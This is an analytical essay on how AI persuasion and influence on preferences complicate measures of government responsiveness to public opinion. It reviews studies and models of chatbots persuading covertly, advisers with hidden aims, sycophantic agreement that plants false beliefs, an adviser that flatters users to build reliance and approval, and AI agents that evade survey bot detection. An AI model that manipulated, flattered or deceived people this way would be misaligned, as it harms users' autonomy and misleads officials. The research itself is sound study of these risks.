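Many political scientists think governments follow the public more than they lead it. *The causal flow between public opinion and policy* (2012) compared the two directions in British data from 1973 to 2006 and found strong evidence that policy followed opinion. Policy also affected opinion, moving it towards the policies of popular governments and away from those of unpopular ones. In the model, λ would be positive for a popular government and negative for an unpopular one. This gives the public some protection from leaders it dislikes, but not from an influencer it trusts.

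Thermostatic reactions also count against the idea that people simply come to like whatever their government does. *Policy Representation* (Soroka and Wlezien 2012) reports such reactions in many policy areas and several countries.

However, these thermostatic reactions are good evidence only against total control of opinion, and weak evidence against partial control. Suppose residents adapt halfway to whatever budget their library gets. If the council raises the budget by $100,000, residents' preferred budget rises by $50,000, so the extra amount they ask for falls by $50,000. A survey would record an ordinary thermostatic reaction, even though the council had changed what residents wanted. The reaction would disappear only if residents adapted completely.

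Opinion also tends to move in parallel across income groups and parties. This fits better with everybody reacting to the same events or policies than with people just copying their own party's leaders, which should move Democrats and Republicans apart whenever the parties move apart. But parallel movement would also occur if one source influenced everybody, as a widely used AI system might.

The news media could be such a source. Wlezien and Soroka's *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* examined American coverage of defence, welfare and health care, and found that it mostly reflected policy and public preferences instead of driving them. This makes the press less likely to have caused the parallel movement in those areas.

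The two sides are easier to reconcile if influence runs both ways. Breznau (2017), in *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*, argues that opinion and social policy cause each other, and that most earlier research modelled only one direction at a time. Governments could follow the public's general demand for more or less spending while partisans copy their leaders on particular bills. The evidence that opinion leads policy is strong enough to reject the idea that measured responsiveness is entirely an illusion. But most of that evidence comes from decades when changing millions of minds was slow and expensive, and when other politicians and the press could usually contradict anyone who tried.

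### Choosing the majority

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do if AI made persuasion cheap. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers. It can adopt that policy only if at least half the public supports it, but it can pay to change people's minds first. Larger shifts in opinion cost more. Policy never goes against a majority, much as in case A, but the elite influences what the majority wants.

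Suppose getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting support by a fraction *x* of the public costs *kx*². In the last period, when there is no future to plan for, the elite will pay at most 1 to shift support, so the largest shift it will pay for is √(1/*k*).

| Cost of persuasion, *k* | Largest shift worth paying for | Opposing majorities it can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | up to 60% |
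| 25 | 20 points | up to 70% |
| 4 | 50 points | any |

The reach doubles each time the cost falls to a quarter of its previous level. In the first two rows, a large enough majority can still stop the elite, but in the last row, the public's original opinion has no effect on policy. A researcher who compared policy with majority opinion after the persuasion would find no violation of majority rule in any row.

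If the elite expects to stay in power, it also has to prepare for changes in its own wishes. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will either leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split. When support is close to 50 percent, the elite can get a majority for either policy by shifting opinion slightly. The elite moves opinion further at each step when persuasion takes fewer resources. The proof of this treats the value of the elite's future position as fixed, although that value would change too. Simulations without this assumption gave the same pattern.

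Such a society could look very responsive. Public opinion would stay near 50 percent, and policy would follow each time it tipped slightly one way or the other. A researcher might conclude that even tiny changes in public opinion moved the government. Two parties competing for the same voters can also end up with about half each, so an evenly divided public is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

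When two opposed elites take turns in power, the rival can also exploit an even split, so the current leader may prefer to build a majority that the rival will find too expensive to overturn. This takes about 70 percent support when *k* is 25. The public would then look united, and policy would match what most people wanted for as long as the majority held. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, no majority is safe from the rival, and in the simulations opinion returns to an even split.

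Kunievsky does not assume that the elite is selfish. The model applies equally well to a government that has good evidence for a policy and needs time to convince voters. A fall in the effect of people's original opinions is therefore not always harmful, since some of those opinions may have been mistaken.

The model also assumes an unusually passive public, whose opinion stays where the last elite left it and can be changed only by the elite in power. Jacobs and Shapiro describe real publics that keep their basic values and hear from the other side. The model probably fits best where people have no settled view and hear mostly from one source.

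## Evidence that AI systems shift preferences

How badly responsiveness can mislead depends on λ, the share of people's preferences that comes from the influencer. Researchers have estimated how far AI systems shift people's views through conversations, writing assistants and social media feeds. The effects are large when researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a persuasive chatbot, and much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

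### Paid conversations

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Ratings shifted 11.8 points more among participants who talked with one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o than in a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

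Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with only 1.6 extra points of persuasive effect, and giving the model details about the participant added less than half a point. Instructing it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also improved a small open-source model by having it draft several replies and send the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to influence people this way doesn't need to own a leading AI company.

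Views of presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked for about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards him. Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot. The effects were weaker but still visible a month later. Scientific American reports more striking results among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

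AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours each preparing. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted those views by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI's messages as short and slow as a debater's, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

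AI can also change what officials hear without changing what people want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with AI about either real petitions or an unrelated topic. The petition conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. This effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A legislator who uses petitions to gauge public opinion could therefore see a surge in demand when few people have changed their minds.

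### When people choose the subject

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on an assigned subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The table gives the effects, including in standard deviations, which express a shift relative to the spread of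 people's views.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Suppose someone starts at 2 on the five-point scale and the chatbot argues for 5. The average shift from an open conversation would take her about 16 percent of the way to 5, and the average shift from hidden persuasion would take her less than 2 percent of the way. These percentages are rough values of λ for this issue.

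The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the treatment group's conversations. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity explains only part of the small effect. Among people who did receive the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, typically with 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in an open conversation.

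A weak model is an unlikely explanation. One of the two models on the platform was a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic, a family that *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found more persuasive than competing models. Both models also persuaded people strongly in a separate paid test.

Although this attempt at persuasion was restrained, people in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully would risk losing more users, at least if they could switch to another chatbot.

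The effects could be larger if a company trained a model to persuade, since the researchers only gave theirs instructions. They could also be smaller outside the experiment, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. Ordinary users also seldom bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026.

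### Help with writing

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and shifted their answers in a survey after the writing task. The survey does not show how long the shift lasted.

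*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. This is a form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, applied to one person's draft. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but it suggests that asking writers whether they agree with their text would be a poor test of the assistant's influence, because they could honestly say yes even if they would have written something quite different alone.

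AI can also give readers the wrong impression of a writer whose views have not changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines systematic differences in how people perceive writers and their opinions when the writers use AI. If constituents used AI to write to their legislator, she might respond faithfully to opinions they did not quite hold.

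### Advice, and conversations outside the laboratory

The chatbot in the basic income study had to wait for a chance to influence the user, but an assistant gets one as soon as somebody asks which product to buy. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an assistant. One assistant aimed only to benefit the user, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The two assistants with hidden aims shifted people's decisions and their ratings of the options, and the one without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them. The trial shows that people are vulnerable to manipulation when they ask for advice, but it is too small to estimate precisely how vulnerable.

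*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that depended on the user's own values. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

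The most common severe rating was for the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

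Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to others. Even conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above average, though those in which they had acted against their values were rated below average. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what people would have believed without Claude. It also describes a kind of influence that λ does not capture well. Claude created the risk of false beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already suspected, rather than by steering everyone towards the same view. If Claude pushed some people to the left and others equally far to the right, average opinion would stay the same even though many people's preferences had changed.

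### Social media feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not measurably change which party they identified with.

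Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. This may explain why a large earlier study found no political effects when it replaced Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Its participants had already been exposed to those algorithms, perhaps for years.

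The effect on X was more than three times as large as the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot, though the comparison is rough because the studies measured different opinions. Only 24 percent of the users on X had been using the chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one, and they may react to the algorithm differently from other users.

People outside the platforms can also change feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five rankings, most of which favoured posts that might reduce hostility between the parties. On average, the rankings reduced an index of that hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the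 other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a similar extension that moved hostile political posts up or down on X. According to Stray and colleagues, its effect was 2.1 degrees. Both experiments show that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not how much it changes what they want from government, because someone can come to dislike the other party less without changing her mind about taxes.

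### How far a platform can move people

Responsiveness asks how far an outcome moves when people's preferences change. *Performative power* reverses the question and asks how far people move when a platform changes what it does. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes it as a platform's ability to steer a population. For *n* users, it is

max E[(1/*n*) Σ dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))],

where the maximum runs over the actions *f* that the platform could take. *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does or wants at present, *z*(*u*, *f*) is what she would do or want after action *f*, and "dist" measures the distance between them. The researcher decides what to include. In *Performative Power* (2022), the users of a video platform can be viewers, whose viewing habits might change, or creators, whose videos might.

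Distances cannot cancel out, so this measure detects influence even when the average does not change. Suppose a platform makes one resident want $100,000 more for the library and another want $100,000 less. The average amount they want does not change, but the platform's performative power over them is at least $100,000.

Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the platform's action, so they usually have only average effects. The average distance that people move is at least as large as the average shift in one direction, so an experiment gives a minimum for performative power. That minimum is 0.49 points on the five-point scale for the open conversation about basic income, and 0.05 for the hidden persuasion. Which figure applies depends on whether the platform could get its users to complete an open conversation.

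If the assistant's owner had high performative power, that would be a warning sign of case A, in which councils follow wishes that the assistant has shaped. Residents can be confident that high responsiveness reflects their own influence only if nobody with a stake in the outcome can easily change what residents want.

### From weeks to years

A society's preferences form over years, so how long these effects last matters as much as how large they are at first. Most of the follow-ups come from paid conversations. The last row of the table comes from a side test in the basic income study, in which people had to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke well of it.

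| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on a political issue | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI, on a British policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| A human persuader, on a British policy | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| A chatbot that favoured social media | 3 weeks | 60% |

If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The 14 percent in the second row suggests that most of the effect fades quickly but a small part lasts much longer, although the figures come from different studies. In the comparison with human experts, AI raised charitable donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but about four and a half months later Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation.

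Suppose a chatbot covertly persuaded people on one issue for ten years, shifting their opinions by another 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks. If each shift faded completely before the next, opinions would never move much further than they did in the experiment. If 14 percent of each shift were permanent, the total after ten years would be about 0.3 standard deviations, almost as large as the immediate effect of an open conversation. If each shift lasted in full, the total would be 2.2 standard deviations. The weekly surveys in the basic income study did not clearly show the effect growing, which is evidence against the last possibility, but eight weeks is too short to distinguish between the other two. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

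Experiments on individuals also don't show what happens when an influence reaches everybody. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, because users affect one another and creators would adapt their posts. But if political opponents both used persuasive chatbots, some of the effects might cancel out. AI may also replace other sources of persuasion, such as partisan television, so its net effect depends on what people would otherwise have watched or read. None of these experiments measures λ for a country or compares a society that has used AI for years with a similar one that has not.

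### Survey answers from machines

AI can also corrupt the record of what people want without changing anyone's mind. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to answer online surveys. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent evaded detection and gave answers indistinguishable from a person's.

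A few AI-generated answers could reverse a poll's apparent majority on a closely divided issue. Suppose 52 percent of the public supports a bill, and a poll receives 1,500 answers, including 75 from AI agents that all oppose the bill. The poll would report 49.4 percent support, so a legislature that passed the bill would appear to have gone against public opinion.

Contamination could also make a government look more responsive than it is, because it can shrink the measured differences in opinion and so steepen the slope. State estimates that rely too heavily on data from other states can have the same effect. If a fifth of the answers came from agents that never changed their views, a true slope of 1 would appear as 1.25.

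It is unclear how common such answers are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses different risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a later study, which found that AI chatbots had not yet infiltrated online surveys. Some of that study's authors also have ties to Prolific. An outside researcher called the analysis rigorous but warned of a broader problem with human fraud. The Association for Psychological Science similarly describes people who fill in surveys under false pretences for money, and whose answers researchers can mistake for a bot's.

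The persuasion experiments are vulnerable to the same problem because many recruit participants online. If a tenth of the participants were AI agents whose answers never changed, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 9. If the agents instead changed their answers to appear persuaded, the measured effect could be larger than the true one.

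## Choosing a baseline for preferences that AI has influenced

To correct a responsiveness figure for AI's influence, a researcher must decide which preferences count as people's own. In the library assistant model, these were the baseline preferences *P*₀, the budget residents would want without the assistant. Researchers can estimate *P*₀ in at least four ways, which can give very different answers for the same town.

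Suppose residents now want $400,000 and the assistant's owner favours $200,000. Rearranging the model's equation gives the assistant's share of what residents want:

λ = (*P*₀ − *P*) / (*P*₀ − *T*).

The table applies this to case A, where the council spends 80 cents for each dollar residents ask for, so the residents' own influence is 0.8(1 − λ).

| Baseline | *P*₀ | λ | Residents' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
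| What they wanted before the assistant arrived | $500,000 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| What similar people without the assistant want | $600,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| What they want after deliberating | $450,000 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| What they stand by after learning how the assistant influenced them | $400,000 | 0 | 0.80 |

### Four candidates

Using preferences recorded before the assistant arrived requires only an old survey, if somebody ran one. But preferences change for other reasons too. If a new school had opened since the survey, residents might have come to want $600,000 even without the assistant, and the old figure of $500,000 would understate the assistant's influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's historical preferences will fit them less and less as values change. Making choices can itself change preferences. According to *Moral Change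 or Noise?* (2025), people may start with complicated ways of making moral decisions and simplify them as they make more choices.

Comparing users with similar people who never used the assistant solves the problem of the new school, because the school would affect both groups. But this comparison requires the groups to differ only in their exposure to the assistant, and people who avoid AI probably differ in other ways. They may also pick up the assistant's views from friends who use it.

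For the third baseline, a sample of residents might spend a weekend questioning experts and arguing with one another before naming a budget. This would record their considered wishes, but whoever picks the experts also influences the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat any attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention. They cite a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of death rates. Deliberation may also change minds for reasons unrelated to the assistant. To separate the effect of deliberation from that of the assistant, researchers would also need a deliberating group whose members had never used the assistant.

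The last baseline lets residents judge the influence themselves. Researchers tell them what the owner wanted and how the assistant presented the subject, then ask for their preferences again. However, the assistant may have changed the standards by which residents judge its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, because that is an easier way to satisfy her. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and approves of what it did, though her earlier self would have been horrified. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) similarly observes that people who have gradually handed their judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied, so it does not accept their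 consent as evidence of autonomy. Disclosure can also lead people to drop a sound opinion because they resent where they got it.

### Why no single rule worked

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI system whose actions can change what its user wants. Four of them resemble the four baselines.

| The system serves | Nearest baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first preferences | Before exposure | It holds her to wishes she would have outgrown |
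| The preferences she would have had without it | Similar people without AI | It cannot help her improve on them |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | After deliberation | Somebody has to choose |
| Her final preferences | Endorsement | It gains by changing her into someone easier to please |

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want at first. He rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three rounds. A system that considers only his final preferences will convert him even if it has just one round.

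Serving a person's initial preferences isn't safe either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system designed to satisfy his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule protects Bob, because the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories. But in his case and many others, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. An educational or therapeutic assistant following this rule might never say anything useful.

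They also found that retelling an example with a different story but the same mathematics could make the same influence seem desirable. Many people would approve, for example, if the system had introduced Bob to something worthwhile that he initially disliked. No formula that contains only the preferences and the ratings could distinguish the two stories.

Later work mostly proposes several conditions instead of looking for a single rule. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that systems with more power over people's preferences should meet stronger requirements: people should endorse the changes on reflection, know about the influence, and be able to contest and reverse it. It also calls for measures of well-being that do not depend on the preferences in question. Kanwal and Tran likewise accept that AI will influence people and try to set limits on that influence.

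### A limit on how far preferences move

One of their limits is *bounded influence*. Let θ(*t*) be a person's preferences at time *t*, π the way the AI system behaves, and π₀ a reference policy, meaning some other way it could have behaved. The gap between the two courses is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ(*t*)] under π, E[θ(*t*)] under π₀),

where *d* measures distance. The system must keep the sum of these gaps over time below a budget *B*, and each gap below a limit *L*.

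Suppose *B* is $100,000 and *L* is $40,000 over four years. One library assistant moves residents $10,000 further from the reference course each year, so the gaps are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Another moves them $40,000 in the first year, and the gap then shrinks by $10,000 a year. Both assistants just pass. Kanwal and Tran intend *L* to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap at any one time. To limit the speed, they would need to cap how much the gap can grow from one year to the next.

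The formula compares averages, so a researcher who applies it to a whole town can also miss influence that pushes residents in opposite directions. A measurement of performative power would show that influence.

The condition still needs a baseline, since somebody has to choose π₀. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose lives would otherwise include addiction, discrimination or violence. Under that baseline, an assistant that helped someone quit gambling would use up its budget as fast as one that got her addicted.

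### An adviser that can only talk

People can lose control to an AI adviser even if what they want stays the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking its directions. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not find the route alone, though she still wants to reach the same places.

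In the model, *x* is the state of the person's affairs and ε is her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. With *H* for what happens when she acts on her own and *D* for what happens when she acts on a message *m*, the first equation is

(1) *x*(*t* + 1) ~ (1 − ε)*H*(*x*) + ε*D*(*x*, *m*).

The sign ~ means that chance plays a part: with probability ε she does what the message directs, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to

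(2) ε(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(*m*)(1 − ε(*t*)).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, her reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19. Each step is smaller because less independence remains. If δ is 0.05 instead, her reliance levels off at two-thirds.

The third equation measures her loss:

(3) Loss(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)].

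*V*(alone) is what the original person could have attained from the start without the adviser. *V*(*t*) is what she can expect from time *t* onwards, given her reliance on the adviser and what it actually tells her. Both measure how well she gets what she originally wanted, so an adviser that helps her get it reduces the loss.

Drawing on Pettit's account of domination, Oberman also calculates what she could still guarantee herself if the adviser turned against her. Suppose she gets 1 per round for a task she values and follows the adviser half the time. She can still get the full 1 with a kind adviser, but she can guarantee herself only 0.5.

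### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In Oberman's example, an adviser can gain approval by building its user's reliance, because people who rely on it more rate the same answer more highly. Each round, it can give the most helpful answer, which earns 1, or a flattering message that builds reliance, which earns 0.9. The user's current reliance is added to either amount. Each flattering message closes 1 percent of the gap between her reliance and full reliance, and approval in each round counts 5 percent less than in the round before.

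Flattery in the first round therefore costs 0.1 and, in a session of *n* rounds, brings in

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

This is 0.097 for fifteen rounds and 0.102 for sixteen. The adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one.

At sixteen rounds, the harm is tiny. Only the first flattering message gains the adviser more than it loses, and the user's reliance rises to 1 percent. But if the relationship had no end and reliance never faded, Oberman's formula implies that the adviser would flatter her for 64 rounds, until she followed it about 47 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real assistant. The example still shows that the same adviser with the same rewards can be harmless in short sessions but harmful in long ones, so a test at launch could miss the problem. Erasing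 the adviser's influence every fifteen rounds would remove its reason to build reliance, and an enforced cap on reliance would limit the user's later losses, but neither would recover what the adviser had already steered away from her.

Oberman covers only reliance and leaves changing wants for later work. One can occur without the other, as with the driver, whose ε is high but whose λ is zero because she still chooses where to go. Equation (3) could not cover changing wants without modification, because it measures everything against what the person wanted at the start. Someone who came to love opera through an adviser and gave up football for it would be counted as having lost football. The model also treats a person's unaided abilities as fixed, although Oberman notes that they fade with disuse.

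### Teachers change minds too

The hardest objection to any baseline is that no preference is free of influence. Parents, schools, friends and advertisements shaped what residents wanted before the assistant arrived. Much of this influence is welcome. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach tolerance and self-control, and that health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If a good argument persuades residents to spend less on the library, it seems wrong to say that they have lost influence over the budget.

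*P*₀ only has to leave out one particular influence, which answers part of the objection. Similarly, a medical trial can measure a drug's effect without finding a patient whom nothing else has affected.

The other part is stronger. A good teacher might have a high λ, so a high λ alone is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. Suppose residents would have wanted $600,000 without the assistant. Accurate information about the cost of a new roof lowers this to $500,000, and false claims about falling visitor numbers lower it to $400,000. The assistant's total share is 0.5. If the researcher accepts the information about the roof as legitimate influence and treats $500,000 as the residents' own wish, the share falls to a third.

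That second figure depends on a judgement, which people will dispute, about which influences are acceptable. Researchers should therefore publish both figures, so that readers who reject the judgement can still use the total.

### Tests of legitimate influence

A common test for preferences that AI has influenced is whether manipulation caused the change. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, argue that AI can change people's values without their noticing and alienate them from who they are, and that designers should guard against this even when nobody manipulates anyone. They are replying to a critic, Aboodi, who thinks inauthentic value changes are a problem only if manipulation causes them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, adds that the usual accounts of manipulation require an intention, which is often impossible to find in a social media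 algorithm. Graff's alternative is to ask whether people act for real reasons that fit their commitments and life plans.

*4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* looks instead at how the change came about, and counts it as illegitimate if the person could not direct or correct the process. A related abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, adds that AI should not prevent legitimate changes either. A strict limit on AI's influence might prevent them.

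*Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, did not count a change of values as distortion if the user had reflected on Claude's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it represented their own values. This rule sensibly leaves room for learning, but it relies on the user's satisfaction, which *Situating Vulnerability* treats as unreliable.

Suppose a company tunes a video feed only to increase viewing time, and for years the feed shows a woman clips about wasteful councils. She comes to want a smaller library and is happy with her new opinion. Her opinion passes the manipulation test, because nobody meant to change her mind. Buijsman and colleagues might object that she never noticed the change. Graff would ask whether the opinion fits the rest of what she cares about. For the test of course correction, it matters whether she could have seen what the feed was doing and turned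 it off.

Questions about the process seem the most useful for measurement. A researcher can check whether the woman knew who chose the videos, could find opposing views and could leave. None of these checks relies on her opinion, which the feed may have changed. Reversibility, however, is a poor requirement if applied strictly. People who learn that smoking causes cancer cannot easily unlearn it, but knowing it does not make them less free.

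In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed any attempt by AI to influence them, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias.

### A study with an unexposed group

Researchers could estimate λ if a company launched a library assistant in randomly chosen towns and kept it out of others for several years. They would randomise towns instead of individuals because neighbours talk to one another. Before the launch, they would survey residents in every town and ask the assistant many times, in different words, to find out which budget it favours. Every year they would survey residents again, including those in the launch towns who never used the assistant, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

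Suppose that after three years, residents want $600,000 on average in the towns without the assistant and $540,000 in the towns with it. If the assistant favours $200,000, then

λ = (600,000 − 540,000) / (600,000 − 200,000) = 0.15.

The calculation breaks down if the assistant favours roughly what residents already want, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero.

Council budgets would help tell case A from case B. Budgets should be $48,000 lower in the launch towns if councils follow residents, as in case A, and the same in both groups if councils follow the owner regardless of what residents want, as in case B. But councillors may use the assistant too, so a lower budget could come from its effect on them.

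The number of towns required depends heavily on λ. If the average wish varies between towns with a standard deviation of $100,000, a study would need about 44 towns in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the $60,000 difference. If λ were only 0.02, roughly the effect of hidden persuasion in the basic income experiment, the study would need about 2,450 per group. If the results of the survey before the launch had a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, using them could reduce these numbers to about 9 and 470. An old survey is therefore useful even if it is a poor baseline by itself.

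Researchers could estimate the other two baselines in the same study. They could invite random samples from both groups of towns to deliberate. At the end, they could tell residents of the launch towns what the assistant had favoured and ask them again what they prefer.

To measure preferences the assistant has not influenced, the company would have to withhold it from the start. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which giving up Facebook made people less polarised and raised their reported well-being, though they also followed less news. Researchers can thus randomly assign people to give up a platform, but the experiment does not show what those people would have wanted if they had never used it. On X, switching off the algorithm did not undo its effects.

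Even a group without the library assistant would probably use other AI systems. If those systems favoured the same budget, both groups would move towards it, and the study would measure only the library assistant's additional effect.
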